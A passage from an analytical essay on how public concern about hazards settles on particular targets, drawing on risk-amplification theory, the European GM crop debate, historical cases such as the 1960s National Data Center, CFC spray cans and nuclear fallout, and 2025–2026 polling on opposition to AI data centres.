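The petition example assumes that residents already know about both targets. Most people learn about a hazard at second or third hand, and Kasperson and colleagues describe how the information changes along the way. They compare society to a stereo receiver, with news of a hazard passing through "amplification stations" that include scientists, public agencies, reporters, activists and groups of friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others and leaves some out. Weakening a message can matter as much as strengthening it, and Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking and indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, as serious hazards that drew relatively little public interest.

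Part of a hazard can disappear from discussion before the public has a chance to choose what to focus on, which a cascade model does not explain. In 1984 the EPA was assessing ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were already intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of EDB into the air. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from the air. No campaigner had to steer them away from petrol fumes, because the agency had anticipated their worries, and its assessment then gave them more reason to worry about food and water.

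Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that can amplify a risk: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what associations its words carry. Disputes among experts can make it hard to calm a controversy with expert testimony. When specialists argue in public, listeners may conclude that nobody understands the hazard, even if one of the specialists is right.

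A target can also grow after people have settled on it. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French makers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. Customers had stopped distinguishing the contaminated batches from other cheese with the same name.

Some experimental evidence suggests that messages change as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe work by Moussaïd and colleagues, who sent information about a controversial topic along a chain of people and found that people amplified the risks it described. Because such an experiment isolates conversation from other influences, it cannot show how much of a national controversy comes from conversation and how much from agencies and newspapers, which select information before people pass it on.

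### Limited room

Newspapers have limited front-page space, and legislatures have limited sitting days. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) built a model of social problems around this constraint. They treat public attention as a scarce resource and say that each arena of public debate has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. Problems, and the people promoting them, compete for this limited space. Success in one arena helps in others, as when a newspaper story leads to a hearing and the hearing leads to more stories.

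According to *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, an article that applies the model to blogs, promoters competing for attention have to present a problem dramatically and keep finding new ways to connect it with current events, without boring people by repetition. Downs (1972) had already argued that public interest in most American domestic crises rises and then gives way to boredom, largely regardless of whether conditions have changed. A hazard that stays equally bad for 20 years is therefore at a disadvantage unless an event draws attention to it. For example, scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public attention until the heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

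Love Canal became the focus of public concern about toxic waste. The EPA was already drafting a law on abandoned dumps before the neighbourhood made national news in 1978. Love Canal drew coverage that the general problem had not, because it was a particular place with a school, a playground and frightened parents. In 1980 *Time* put waste sites on its cover and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion of spending over five years. Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage.

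The internet has loosened part of this constraint because websites have no page limit. But readers still have limited time, and a council can still hear only a limited number of items in an evening. More room to publish probably means that more issues compete for attention, and that the competition is harder. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether one AI risk takes attention from another.

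### Who could have done otherwise

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that a difficulty becomes a political problem only when people come to see human action as its cause, which they do by telling causal stories. She classified these stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook account of her scheme, lists four kinds of cause. Accidental causes, such as storms, involve no human purpose. Intentional causes are the actions of people who knowingly do harm. Inadvertent causes are purposeful actions that, through carelessness or ignorance, have results nobody wanted. Mechanical causes are things, such as machines or rigid procedures, that carry out a human design without further guidance.

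The same facts can support several of these stories, and each leads to a different target. At Love Canal, several years of unusually heavy rain made the old waterway overflow in 1976. Told that way, the disaster was an accident and there was nobody to pursue. But local authorities had developed the land around a chemical dump, and a school stood on the site, so it can also be told as a story about carelessness, with the school board and the city as the targets. A third version starts with Hooker, which had put the waste there before selling the site to the board for one dollar. Almost all the residents eventually settled with Hooker's parent company for $20 million. The company was an identifiable culprit with money, and a court could make it pay.

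The experiments on blame in the previous section concern what an individual finds satisfying, while Stone's point is about argument. A campaigner who can show that someone chose to do something can demand that they choose differently, and an opponent's best response is often to present what happened as more of an accident. An AI company does this when it describes a chatbot's offensive reply as an unforeseeable glitch. Its critics will say that the company knew the system was unreliable and released it anyway.

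### Saying what the forum will accept

Even a good story has to reach a forum, which here means a body, such as a council, court or regulator, that can act on a complaint but accepts only certain grounds. Sandman's neighbour resented a company's secrecy but adapted to the forum by arguing about health, the only ground the law recognised.

People usually have several objections to a technology, but the body that decides on it will treat some of them as irrelevant. Campaigners learn from lawyers or from earlier defeats which objections count, and they lead with those. The official record then contains mostly those objections, and readers may mistake them for everything people care about. Someone who raises a health objection, for example, may be sincere but care more about other things.

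Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops is a good place to look for this, because researchers asked people what bothered them when nothing they said could win or lose a case. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2002) reports on 55 focus groups held between 1998 and 2000, 11 each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The European Commission funded the project, known as PABE, and Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, directed it.

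Participants knew little about genetic modification, but their concerns mostly did not rest on false beliefs about it. Marris and colleagues list a dozen recurring questions. Three are about risk assessment: whether anyone had seriously assessed the dangers, whether that assessment included the long term, and how decisions allowed for what nobody could know. The others are mostly about purpose and control, including why we need these crops, who benefits, who decided, why nobody told us before they were in our food, whether regulators can stand up to the companies, and who will be responsible if something goes wrong.

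Officials often blamed such attitudes on BSE, or "mad cow disease". British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that the cattle disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. Officials thought this one disaster had destroyed trust. The focus groups saw BSE as typical of how the responsible institutions behave, had plenty of other examples, and expected the same behaviour over GM crops. If they were right, restoring trust would require changing how those institutions worked, and waiting for memories of BSE to fade would not help.

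Wynne argues that official talk of "risk" displaced these questions. Policy makers treated public concerns either as mistaken beliefs about safety, which called for education, or as "ethical" concerns, which called for an ethics committee. Neither category covered people who asked why anyone needed the crop or who would be responsible for mistakes. Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002), a French report on the study, quoted Wynne as attributing the conflict to the way institutions handled the issue rather than to the technology itself.

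In Marris and colleagues' focus groups, doubts about control were part of the reason people doubted safety. A regulator too weak to enforce its rules makes a crop more dangerous, whatever the laboratory tests show. Marris and colleagues reject the view that safety was a proxy and control was the underlying risk. One of the ten "myths" they attribute to officials and campaigners is that opposition was really about "other" factors, ethical or political. The forum treated the two parts of this worry as separate issues and could consider only one of them.

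Food labels provide the clearest evidence that people adapt to the means available. Participants wanted GM products labelled partly to protect their own health, but some saw labels as a way to boycott the products and "send a message" to manufacturers about concerns unrelated to health. Shoppers cannot vote on who controls agriculture, but they can refuse to buy a product. The European Commission's poll for Eurobarometer's *Europeans, science and technology* (2001), conducted in May and June 2001, is consistent with this. According to a Friends of the Earth campaigner's summary in GMWatch's *Cropgen report highlights absence of evidence on food safety* (2001), 94.6 percent of respondents claimed the right to choose whether to eat GM food, while 59.4 percent thought GM organisms could harm the environment. At least a third of respondents therefore wanted a choice without holding that view.

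Other survey evidence suggests that distrust explains only part of the controversy. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which analyses a November 1999 poll, found widespread opposition to GM food but continued support for medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. If people had opposed GM food only because they resented scientists and regulators, they should have opposed the medical uses too. The focus groups also preferred medical uses, partly because they thought medicines were better tested and had a clearer purpose. People were therefore judging particular institutions and purposes, rather than treating GM food as a symbol of everything they disliked about science.

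The World Trade Organization (WTO) was the narrowest forum in the dispute because its relevant agreement requires countries to base food-safety and plant-health measures on a scientific assessment of risk. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Union had stopped approving GM products. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that several member states had banned products without an adequate risk assessment. It did not rule on whether the products were safe. A government defending a ban had to argue about risk, and it gained nothing by telling the panel that its citizens mainly saw no need for the crops.

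The PABE focus groups raised much the same questions in all five countries, although the controversy was far more intense in some than in others. Their questions also changed little between September 1998 and October 1999, while the public argument in Britain and France grew sharply. Nisbet (2006), who studied 25 years of coverage in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, also asked why plant biotechnology had caused so little controversy in the United States. Similar worries can evidently coexist with very different amounts of conflict, as Granovetter's example suggests. But focus groups show which arguments people use and are a poor measure of how many people hold them or how strongly, so the five publics may have differed in ways that 55 conversations could not detect.

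### Can any of this be wrong?

A sceptic could object that these models explain past events too easily. In *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) ask why the trade magazine *Chemical Week* gave substantial coverage to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, and little to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources. One possible explanation is that Carson described dead birds and blamed a specific culprit, while the later book relied on a computer model and blamed everyone. But if the magazine had ignored Carson, it would have been just as easy to say that the chemical industry does not publicise its critics.

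Some of the researchers concede much of this. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that whether their framework could predict public responses "must await the test of time". Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases because they illustrated the theory well, so those cases cannot also test it. A fair test would include the chemicals that campaigners tried and failed to publicise. *Public Ideas*, a study of academic phrases that became famous, such as "bowling alone", does not try to explain why some ideas succeed, calling the task "exceptionally difficult".

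The objection is weaker if each model's predictions are fixed beforehand. None of the original works makes a prediction about rival targets in quite this form, but each implies one.

| Model | Which target should win | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability cascade (Kuran and Sunstein) | The one with an organised campaign and an example that is easy to repeat | Opinion moves just as much among people who have not heard what others think |
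| Thresholds (Granovetter) | The one that gains its first few supporters soonest, so similar towns may settle on different targets | Similar towns keep choosing the same target, however the first few people behave |
| Social amplification (Kasperson and colleagues) | The part of the hazard that agencies and reporters already emphasise | The public settles on a part that they left out |
| Limited attention (Hilgartner and Bosk) | The newest and most dramatic one, when an arena has room for it | A familiar, undramatic target holds its place for years against fresh competitors |
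| Causal stories (Stone) | The one with an identifiable person or company that could have acted differently | A campaign grows around a harm that its own members regard as an accident |
| Selection by forum | The one that fits the grounds on which a body with power can act | Complainants who know the rules keep leading with objections the body must reject |

The threshold model is the hardest to use because nobody can list a town's thresholds before people act. Researchers can still use it to predict, with some confidence, that even a very good survey of opinion will sometimes fail to identify the target if the first few signatures matter as much as Granovetter's example suggests. They could test this by comparing many similar towns, but they would learn almost nothing from a single town.

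Selection by forum is the easiest explanation to test because statutes and hearing rules are public before anyone complains. A researcher could read the rules for, say, zoning hearings on data centres, predict which objections should dominate, and then count them in the transcripts. A match would not show whether the forum shaped the complaints, because people who already care about noise may seek out the body that deals with noise. A change in the rules would provide a better test. Suppose a council that could consider only noise and traffic gains the power to consider electricity bills. If the same residents start talking about bills at the next meeting, the forum was shaping their complaints.

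## What followed when earlier controversies got their target removed

The two-question test cannot predict what will happen after a campaign gets its target removed, but three American controversies give some idea. In the 1960s, opponents stopped a plan to pool the government's statistics. In 1978, regulators banned a propellant in spray cans. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up testing nuclear weapons in the open air.

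### The data centre that nobody built

In the early 1960s, economists complained that the federal government held huge amounts of data they could not use. A committee led by Richard Ruggles, a Yale economist, spent three years asking agencies what they had. It found that 20 agencies held over 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, according to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history of the episode from inside the Census Bureau. In April 1965 the committee recommended a National Data Center to preserve the tapes and supply researchers with results. The center would have been an archive with a computer, very different from the power-hungry data centers that voters now oppose.

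The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that coordinated federal statistics, hired the economist Edgar Dunn to review the idea. He concluded that moving the tapes to one place would achieve little by itself, because agencies formatted and classified their records differently, so researchers could not link files from different agencies. If agencies adopted common standards, most tapes could stay where they were. Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, drew on interviews with Dunn, Ruggles and other officials, and found that this distinction was soon lost. Dunn had also recommended a small centre and attached a list of 9,000 tapes that might go into it, which readers took for the start of something much larger.

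Congress first heard about the plan in June 1966, when Dunn testified to a Senate subcommittee that was mainly interested in electronic eavesdropping. Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, then examined it in the House from 26 to 28 July. He accepted that the Budget Bureau did not intend to compile dossiers on citizens, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials added tax returns, health data, school records and police files.

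At Gallagher's hearings, the plan's supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for building files on individuals. Their reports had barely mentioned privacy, an omission Dunn later called "a gigantic oversight". He had been writing for government statisticians, who took confidentiality for granted, and after the June hearing he told colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had started the controversy. Better preparation would have helped only so far, because both kinds of system have to match records about the same person, and they differ in what happens to the matched record afterwards. To learn whether job training raises wages, for example, a researcher has to match each trainee's record with that person's later earnings, just as somebody compiling a dossier would.

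Newspapers were hostile to the plan. The *Paterson Evening News*, in Gallagher's home state, ran the headline "A Giant Peeping Tom", and the *Wall Street Journal* urged Congress to kill it. In 1967 the Budget Bureau retreated, promising that the centre would hold data on only a sample of people and firms, and nothing from investigators' files. Officials drafted a bill but nobody introduced it. In the spring of 1968 the Bureau told Gallagher that it had other priorities, and in August his subcommittee recommended postponement until planners worked out how to protect privacy. By 1970 the government had stopped working on the idea.

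### Linked files without a building

Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer whose ideas helped lead to the internet, had explained at Gallagher's hearings why stopping the centre would not be enough. Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* quotes his warning that many large computers with remote access, "if interconnected", could endanger privacy. Somebody could use such a network to assemble a file on a person from records in a dozen places. Baran's talk the next year, *Remarks on the Question of Privacy* (1967), predicted that organisations would connect their systems to save money and improve performance, and that adequate safeguards would come later.

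Baran's proposed safeguards applied to any computer, wherever it was. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a blog post, reproduces part of his testimony, including the list. He recommended that operators scramble data in storage and on communication lines, record who asked for what, and bring in outside auditors to look for hidden ways into the programs. The system should also alert a person if one source made an unusual number of requests. Frank Horton, a Republican member of the subcommittee, asked whether Congress could require a computer that would release only statistics. Baran replied that designers could make misuse difficult, but "foolproof" was a rough word. The system would have to keep the raw records unless researchers knew all their questions in advance.

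Gallagher, the plan's chief opponent, knew that the hazard extended beyond the proposed centre. In 1968 he told *Look* magazine that welfare departments, credit bureaus, hospitals and police forces were putting their files into hundreds of small data centres, and that these "can be linked". He opposed the centre because it was the part of the hazard that was before his subcommittee and that Congress could refuse.

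The underlying risk, as Baran and Gallagher described it, was that somebody would link personal records and use them against people. A Senate survey in 1966 found that federal agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals, including criminal histories and mental health records, and that some confidentiality rules were meaningless or unenforced. Cancelling the centre removed none of those records. The Census Bureau, which had used tax returns to compile statistics since the 1950s, went on matching its records with those of other agencies.

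Because the proposed centre did not exist yet, cancelling it could only prevent the hazard from growing, and nobody can say by how much. Common standards would have made any two files easier to match, for a snoop as well as for an economist. Ruggles, however, argued that centralising files could sometimes protect privacy better where there had been flagrant abuses. Stopping the centre limited the hazard slightly if Gallagher was right about how it would develop, since so much remained outside it, but may have done nothing for privacy if Ruggles was right.

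The source of the outrage is clearer. History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* reports the historian Sarah Igo's view that the centre gave focus to an existing unease about computerised data and was not its main source. The order of events supports her. Congress had spent the first half of the 1960s investigating lie detectors, psychological tests and background checks, and Gallagher had just finished investigating personality tests. In 1968 the Canadian economist T. J. Vander Noot remarked that the plan raised no new privacy problems and had only gathered the old ones "into one large package".

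The unease outlived the plan, as it should have if Igo is right. Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee began a four-year study that found 858 federal data banks. CBS and ABC broadcast investigations of surveillance around the end of 1971. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which requires federal agencies to describe their data collections publicly and restricts them from sharing personal records without consent. Agencies may still share records for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose they were collected for. The data centre was only one of the Act's causes. Legislators also had in mind the FBI's campaign of spying and sabotage against political activists, and the Army's surveillance of protesters.

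The 1974 Act applies to records wherever an agency keeps them, so it addresses Baran's hazard more closely than a ban on one building could. Although there was still no National Data Center in 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that President Trump created, sought data from a range of agencies that year. The administration used some tax and health records for immigration enforcement. States and organisations sued, and critics accused the department of violating the Act.

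### Did Congress overlook private companies?

Holt, a media scholar, calls the defeat of the centre a "pyrrhic victory". She argues that fear of the state "blinded legislators" to what would happen if companies held the data instead, and that companies then took on that role. The historian Margaret O'Mara makes a similar argument in an essay excerpted in History News Network's *The End of Privacy Began in the 1960s*. She says the privacy campaigners of the 1960s allowed today's technology giants to grow so large by demanding openness about data instead of limits on collecting it, and by regulating government but not private industry.

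The second half of O'Mara's claim is too strong. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, four years before the Privacy Act, and it regulates private credit bureaus. It limits who can get a report on a person, makes bureaus drop most of the damaging information after seven years, and lets people find out what is in their file and dispute it. Gallagher's own subcommittee had held hearings on credit bureaus in March 1968, while the data centre was still being debated.

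Others in the debate were also looking at business. In *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society*, Armer (1968) testified to the Senate about a future in which electronic payments could leave a record of every purchase. The law professor Arthur Miller, one of the centre's best-known critics, discussed rules for both sectors. *Personal Privacy in the Computer Age* (Miller, 1969) compared the pressure to regulate computers with the forces that had led to the regulation of airlines, railways and broadcasting.

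The strongest evidence that people saw the wider risk comes from 1973, when an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice for automated personal data systems, both public and private. The Privacy Act adopted many of the code's principles but applied them to federal agencies, which was a political decision. *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, on the Senate's version of the bill, listed among the bill's aims the protection of privacy in other major data banks "of government and society". According to History News Network, free-market politics kept the law narrow, and some senators thought that a government commission investigating a company's data would be as bad as the spying scandals themselves.

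So legislators saw the private hazard, regulated one industry and declined to go further. O'Mara's word "choices" fits that record better than Holt's "blinded". The other half of O'Mara's claim also holds up well, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Privacy Act both focus on letting people see and correct their records and do much less to limit data collection.

Holt's image of a vacuum is harder to defend. The centre would have served economists and government planners. Marketing firms and credit bureaus were already tracking customers, with no general law to stop them, and they would have had the same reasons to continue if the government had built the centre. The private hazard grew alongside the public one, and it is doubtful that the centre's defeat caused the private one.

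### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a warning in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are stable and apparently harmless gases. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Refrigerators, air conditioners and foam factories all used CFCs, but the public argument settled on spray cans. People had them in their bathrooms and could replace them with a pump or a roll-on that did much the same job. Many Americans stopped buying them before any federal rule existed, and Oregon passed a state ban in 1975. In March 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all CFC propellants, effective later that year.

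Molina and Rowland saw ozone loss as the underlying risk, and for anyone who agreed, spray cans were an effective target. In the mid-1970s, sprays accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's. The ban therefore covered about a quarter of world use. The banned sprays probably made up a larger share of annual emissions, because a spray releases its gas at once while a refrigerator may hold it for years.

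The other three-quarters kept growing. Manufacturers reported that world production of the two most common CFCs fell from about 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 600,000 in 1982, then returned to roughly 800,000 by 1987. Demand rose for cooling and foams, and European factories continued to fill spray cans with CFCs. These totals exclude another CFC, a solvent for cleaning electronics. The American ban still did some good because it reduced emissions of chemicals that stay in the air for decades. But by then the public had largely lost interest. In 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering limits on the remaining uses, but it dropped the idea under President Reagan.

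The subject returned in international talks, where each side began by proposing what it had already done at home, as Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. The Europeans could object that a spray ban would let every other use grow, as it had in America, and the Americans could object that European factories had enough spare capacity to raise output for years under a cap. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 instead limited total production and consumption, whatever the gas was used for. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

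The ban on sprays helped lead to the Protocol in two ways. It showed that manufacturers could replace a major use of CFCs quickly and cheaply, and it gave American companies, which had already lost the spray market, a reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules. But nine years passed between the ban and the treaty, and in May 1985 British Antarctic Survey scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Negotiators might have reached a treaty after that discovery even without the ban. The ban at least did not use up the political will for a fuller measure, which is what critics of proxy targets tend to fear.

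### Baby teeth and the bomb

Radioactive fallout gave people who feared nuclear weapons something they could measure. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Tests also spread smaller amounts of radioactive material, including strontium-90, around the world. The body treats strontium much like calcium, so children who drank milk from cows that grazed on contaminated pastures stored it in their bones and teeth.

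In December 1958, a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began the Baby Tooth Survey, asking parents to mail in their children's milk teeth. By 1970 they had collected about 320,000. The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Later measurements showed about 50 times as much in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950. The survey was one of several influences on the nuclear test ban, along with the Cuban missile crisis and years of diplomacy. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones.

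The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections were needed to detect cheating. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980. Even so, strontium-90 in milk soon fell. Parents who had worried about fallout in milk for its own sake, rather than as a proxy for another risk, had been right about the hazard and got most of what they wanted.

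Peace campaigners such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy held that the underlying risk was nuclear war. In their view, fallout was mostly a symptom. Ending the arms race would have stopped it, but the arms race could continue without fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out well over 1,000 underground tests between them, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

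Public concern, by contrast, fell. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) cites polls in which 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did by the mid-1960s. Boyer attributes the decline partly to the treaty, which made the danger seem smaller, and to underground testing, which gave people nothing to see. He also points to the promise of peaceful nuclear power, to deterrence theories that sounded reassuring and too technical to argue with, and to the Vietnam War, which took up the peace movement's energy.

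Boyer's list makes it hard to say how much the treaty contributed. Vietnam alone might have pushed nuclear weapons down the polls, and if Downs is right that public interest in a crisis fades by itself, concern would have declined with or without a treaty. Some of the relief may also have been reasonable. The number of warheads is a poor measure of the chance that somebody will use them, and a person could reasonably have thought war less likely in 1965 than during the missile crisis of October 1962. Boyer thought the reduction in danger was largely an illusion. The growth of the arsenals supports his view, but the polls can't show whether he was right. Concern had returned by June 1982, nearly 19 years after the treaty, when as many as a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race.

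### Why the outcomes differed

| Target removed | Underlying risk, and who held it | What happened to that risk | What happened to the outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Center | Linked personal records (Baran, Gallagher) | It persisted in federal agencies and grew in private companies | It continued and contributed to the Privacy Act |
| CFC spray cans in the United States | Ozone loss (Molina and Rowland) | World CFC production fell, then recovered until a treaty covered every use | It faded, then revived after 1985 |
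| Open-air nuclear tests | Nuclear war (peace campaigners) | Testing moved underground and arsenals grew | It fell sharply for more than 15 years |

In the first case the hazard continued elsewhere, in the second a partial measure was followed by a fuller one, and in the third concern faded while the hazard remained. The target's share of the hazard does not explain these different outcomes. Spray cans accounted for a far larger share of the hazard in their case than the data centre did in its case, yet attention lapsed after the ban on sprays and persisted after the defeat of the data centre.

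New evidence seems to have mattered more. Scandals over government files kept appearing after 1968, and in 1985 measurements from Antarctica made the ozone problem visible again. Acting on a symptom is dangerous because it can remove such evidence. Moving nuclear tests underground removed the fallout that had shown up in children's baby teeth in St. Louis and made the arms race tangible to their parents.

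It also mattered whether someone with power or legal standing kept working on the issue after the public had moved on. Ervin's subcommittee did this for privacy. For ozone, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which later campaigned against Alar, sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate the remaining CFCs. Persistence alone cannot have been enough, because arms control also had specialists, who negotiated several treaties in the 1960s and 1970s. But they faced military establishments that wanted to keep the weapons, while CFC makers could hope to sell the substitutes.

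### What three cases cannot prove

These explanations came after the event, and with three cases it is easy to find a factor that sorts them correctly. The cases are also famous, and they make a useful set because they ended differently. Kuran and Sunstein's examples had the same weakness as evidence. The three cases don't show how often each outcome occurs, and they don't imply that a ban has a one-in-three chance of leading to a fuller measure, because that proportion reflects how the cases were selected.

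How these outcomes look also depends on when one judges them. A writer in 1984 would have grouped CFCs with fallout as cases where the public relaxed and the hazard came back. In 1996, when the United Nations adopted a treaty against all nuclear tests, a writer might have called the 1963 ban a first step, although the later treaty has never entered into force.

We also cannot know what would have happened if the targets had remained. If Congress had approved the data centre, legislators might have written stricter privacy laws to control it, or they might have trusted it and written none. If open-air testing had continued, outrage over fallout might have forced an end to all tests, or children might have gone on drinking contaminated milk, and Boyer's account is compatible with either outcome.

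The ozone case shows that removing a proxy target doesn't always end the pressure for further action, and the years after 1963 show that a partial victory doesn't reliably build towards a complete one. Three cases can't show which outcome is usual. To find that out, a researcher would have to list everything that legislators banned or cancelled in some period, including the forgotten items, and follow each for the same number of years.

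## Data centres as the target of anger about AI

In March 2025, 65 percent of American voters supported building data centres across the country and 14 percent opposed it. By April 2026, support had fallen to about 36 percent and opposition had risen to 53 percent, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. In March 2025, most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres in their own communities.

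### A year of polls and pauses

Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, provides the clearest evidence of rising opposition because it has asked the public four times whether they would support or oppose a data centre near where they live. In August 2025, 43 percent were in support and 42 percent were opposed. Opposition then reached 51 percent in February 2026, about 70 percent in May and 75 percent in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

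Other pollsters asked different questions and also found majorities opposed. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a survey from 2 to 18 March 2026, 71 percent opposed building data centres for AI in their local area, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), University of Virginia researchers asked more than 3,200 adults whether they would favour a new local data centre "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology", and about 65 percent were opposed.

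Opinion was less settled at the start of the year. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* describes a January survey of 8,512 adults, in which 39 percent thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent thought they were mostly good. For home energy costs, 38 percent said mostly bad and 6 percent mostly good. More people thought data centres were good than bad for local jobs and tax revenue. On each question, more than half chose neither "good" nor "bad".

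Politicians have been more cautious than voters. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on the largest data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that she would have signed a version that exempted the town of Jay, which had found a data centre to replace its closed mill. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it and in July instead ordered a pause of up to a year on some state environmental permits. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium. Heatmap found in May that most Americans supported the idea, including 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans.

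Local governments have done most of the blocking. By August, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centres. *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats*, in The New Republic, reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member seeking re-election who had voted for a data centre, although the project is going ahead for now. Clark and colleagues counted 88 cancelled projects between 2021 and May 2026. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a monitoring project, counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Its rate is higher partly because it also counts delayed projects.

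### Why one poll finds 71 percent and another 34

In May 2026 Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI laboratories, surveyed 6,872 registered voters. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 38 percent would support a data centre near their home and 34 percent would oppose one, less than half the share opposed in Gallup's poll two months earlier.

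Part of the explanation is whether a survey lets people decline to take a side. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* and ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) both report surveys in which at least a quarter of respondents took no side. The last column below excludes them.

| Survey (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure | Opposed, among those who took a side |
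|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | about 25% | about 4% | about 74% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Milltown, May | 34% | 38% | 28% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |

Gallup and Annenberg polled at about the same time and reported results 22 points apart, but their results are nearly the same among respondents who had an opinion. Milltown's result is still an outlier, because opposition would have reached only 62 percent even if all of its undecided respondents had opposed the building.

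Neither the date nor the choice of registered voters explains the rest of the gap, because Heatmap surveyed registered voters in the same month and found 71 percent opposed. Gallup's mention of AI probably explains little of it either. In April, Change Research asked some voters a question that mentioned AI and others one that described data centres only as places that store and process data. National opposition was 55 percent with the mention and 51 percent without it, and the difference was minimal at the local level.

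Milltown may have phrased its question more gently, asked other questions first or recruited an unusual panel. The published figures do not show which. More of its respondents also supported a moratorium on new data centres (49 percent) than supported blocking one near them. Clark and colleagues found that about 10 percent of their sample supported both some kind of ban and a data centre in their own county. They attributed this to confusion, but some of these people may have wanted the data centre built after a pause for officials to write rules.

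### The case that the building stands for AI

Milltown concluded that "the backlash against data centers is about more than data centers". The argument has three premises and draws on several surveys.

1. People's opinions of AI and technology companies predict opposition better than how close they live to a data centre.
2. People object to data centres more than to other buildings that would do them as much harm.
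3. Putting the harm in perspective hardly changes anyone's mind.

If all three are true, water use and noise are unlikely to be the main reason for the opposition, and AI is the obvious alternative. The data centre would then be a proxy target, and the underlying risk would be whatever each opponent fears from AI, such as losing a job or living under more surveillance.

The first premise is Milltown's own finding, reported in Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). Public First (2026), the polling firm that ran ITIF's survey, also found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. The premise is probably true, but the correlation doesn't show which attitude came first. Someone who hates the building may come to dislike the technology inside it, as the affect heuristic predicts.

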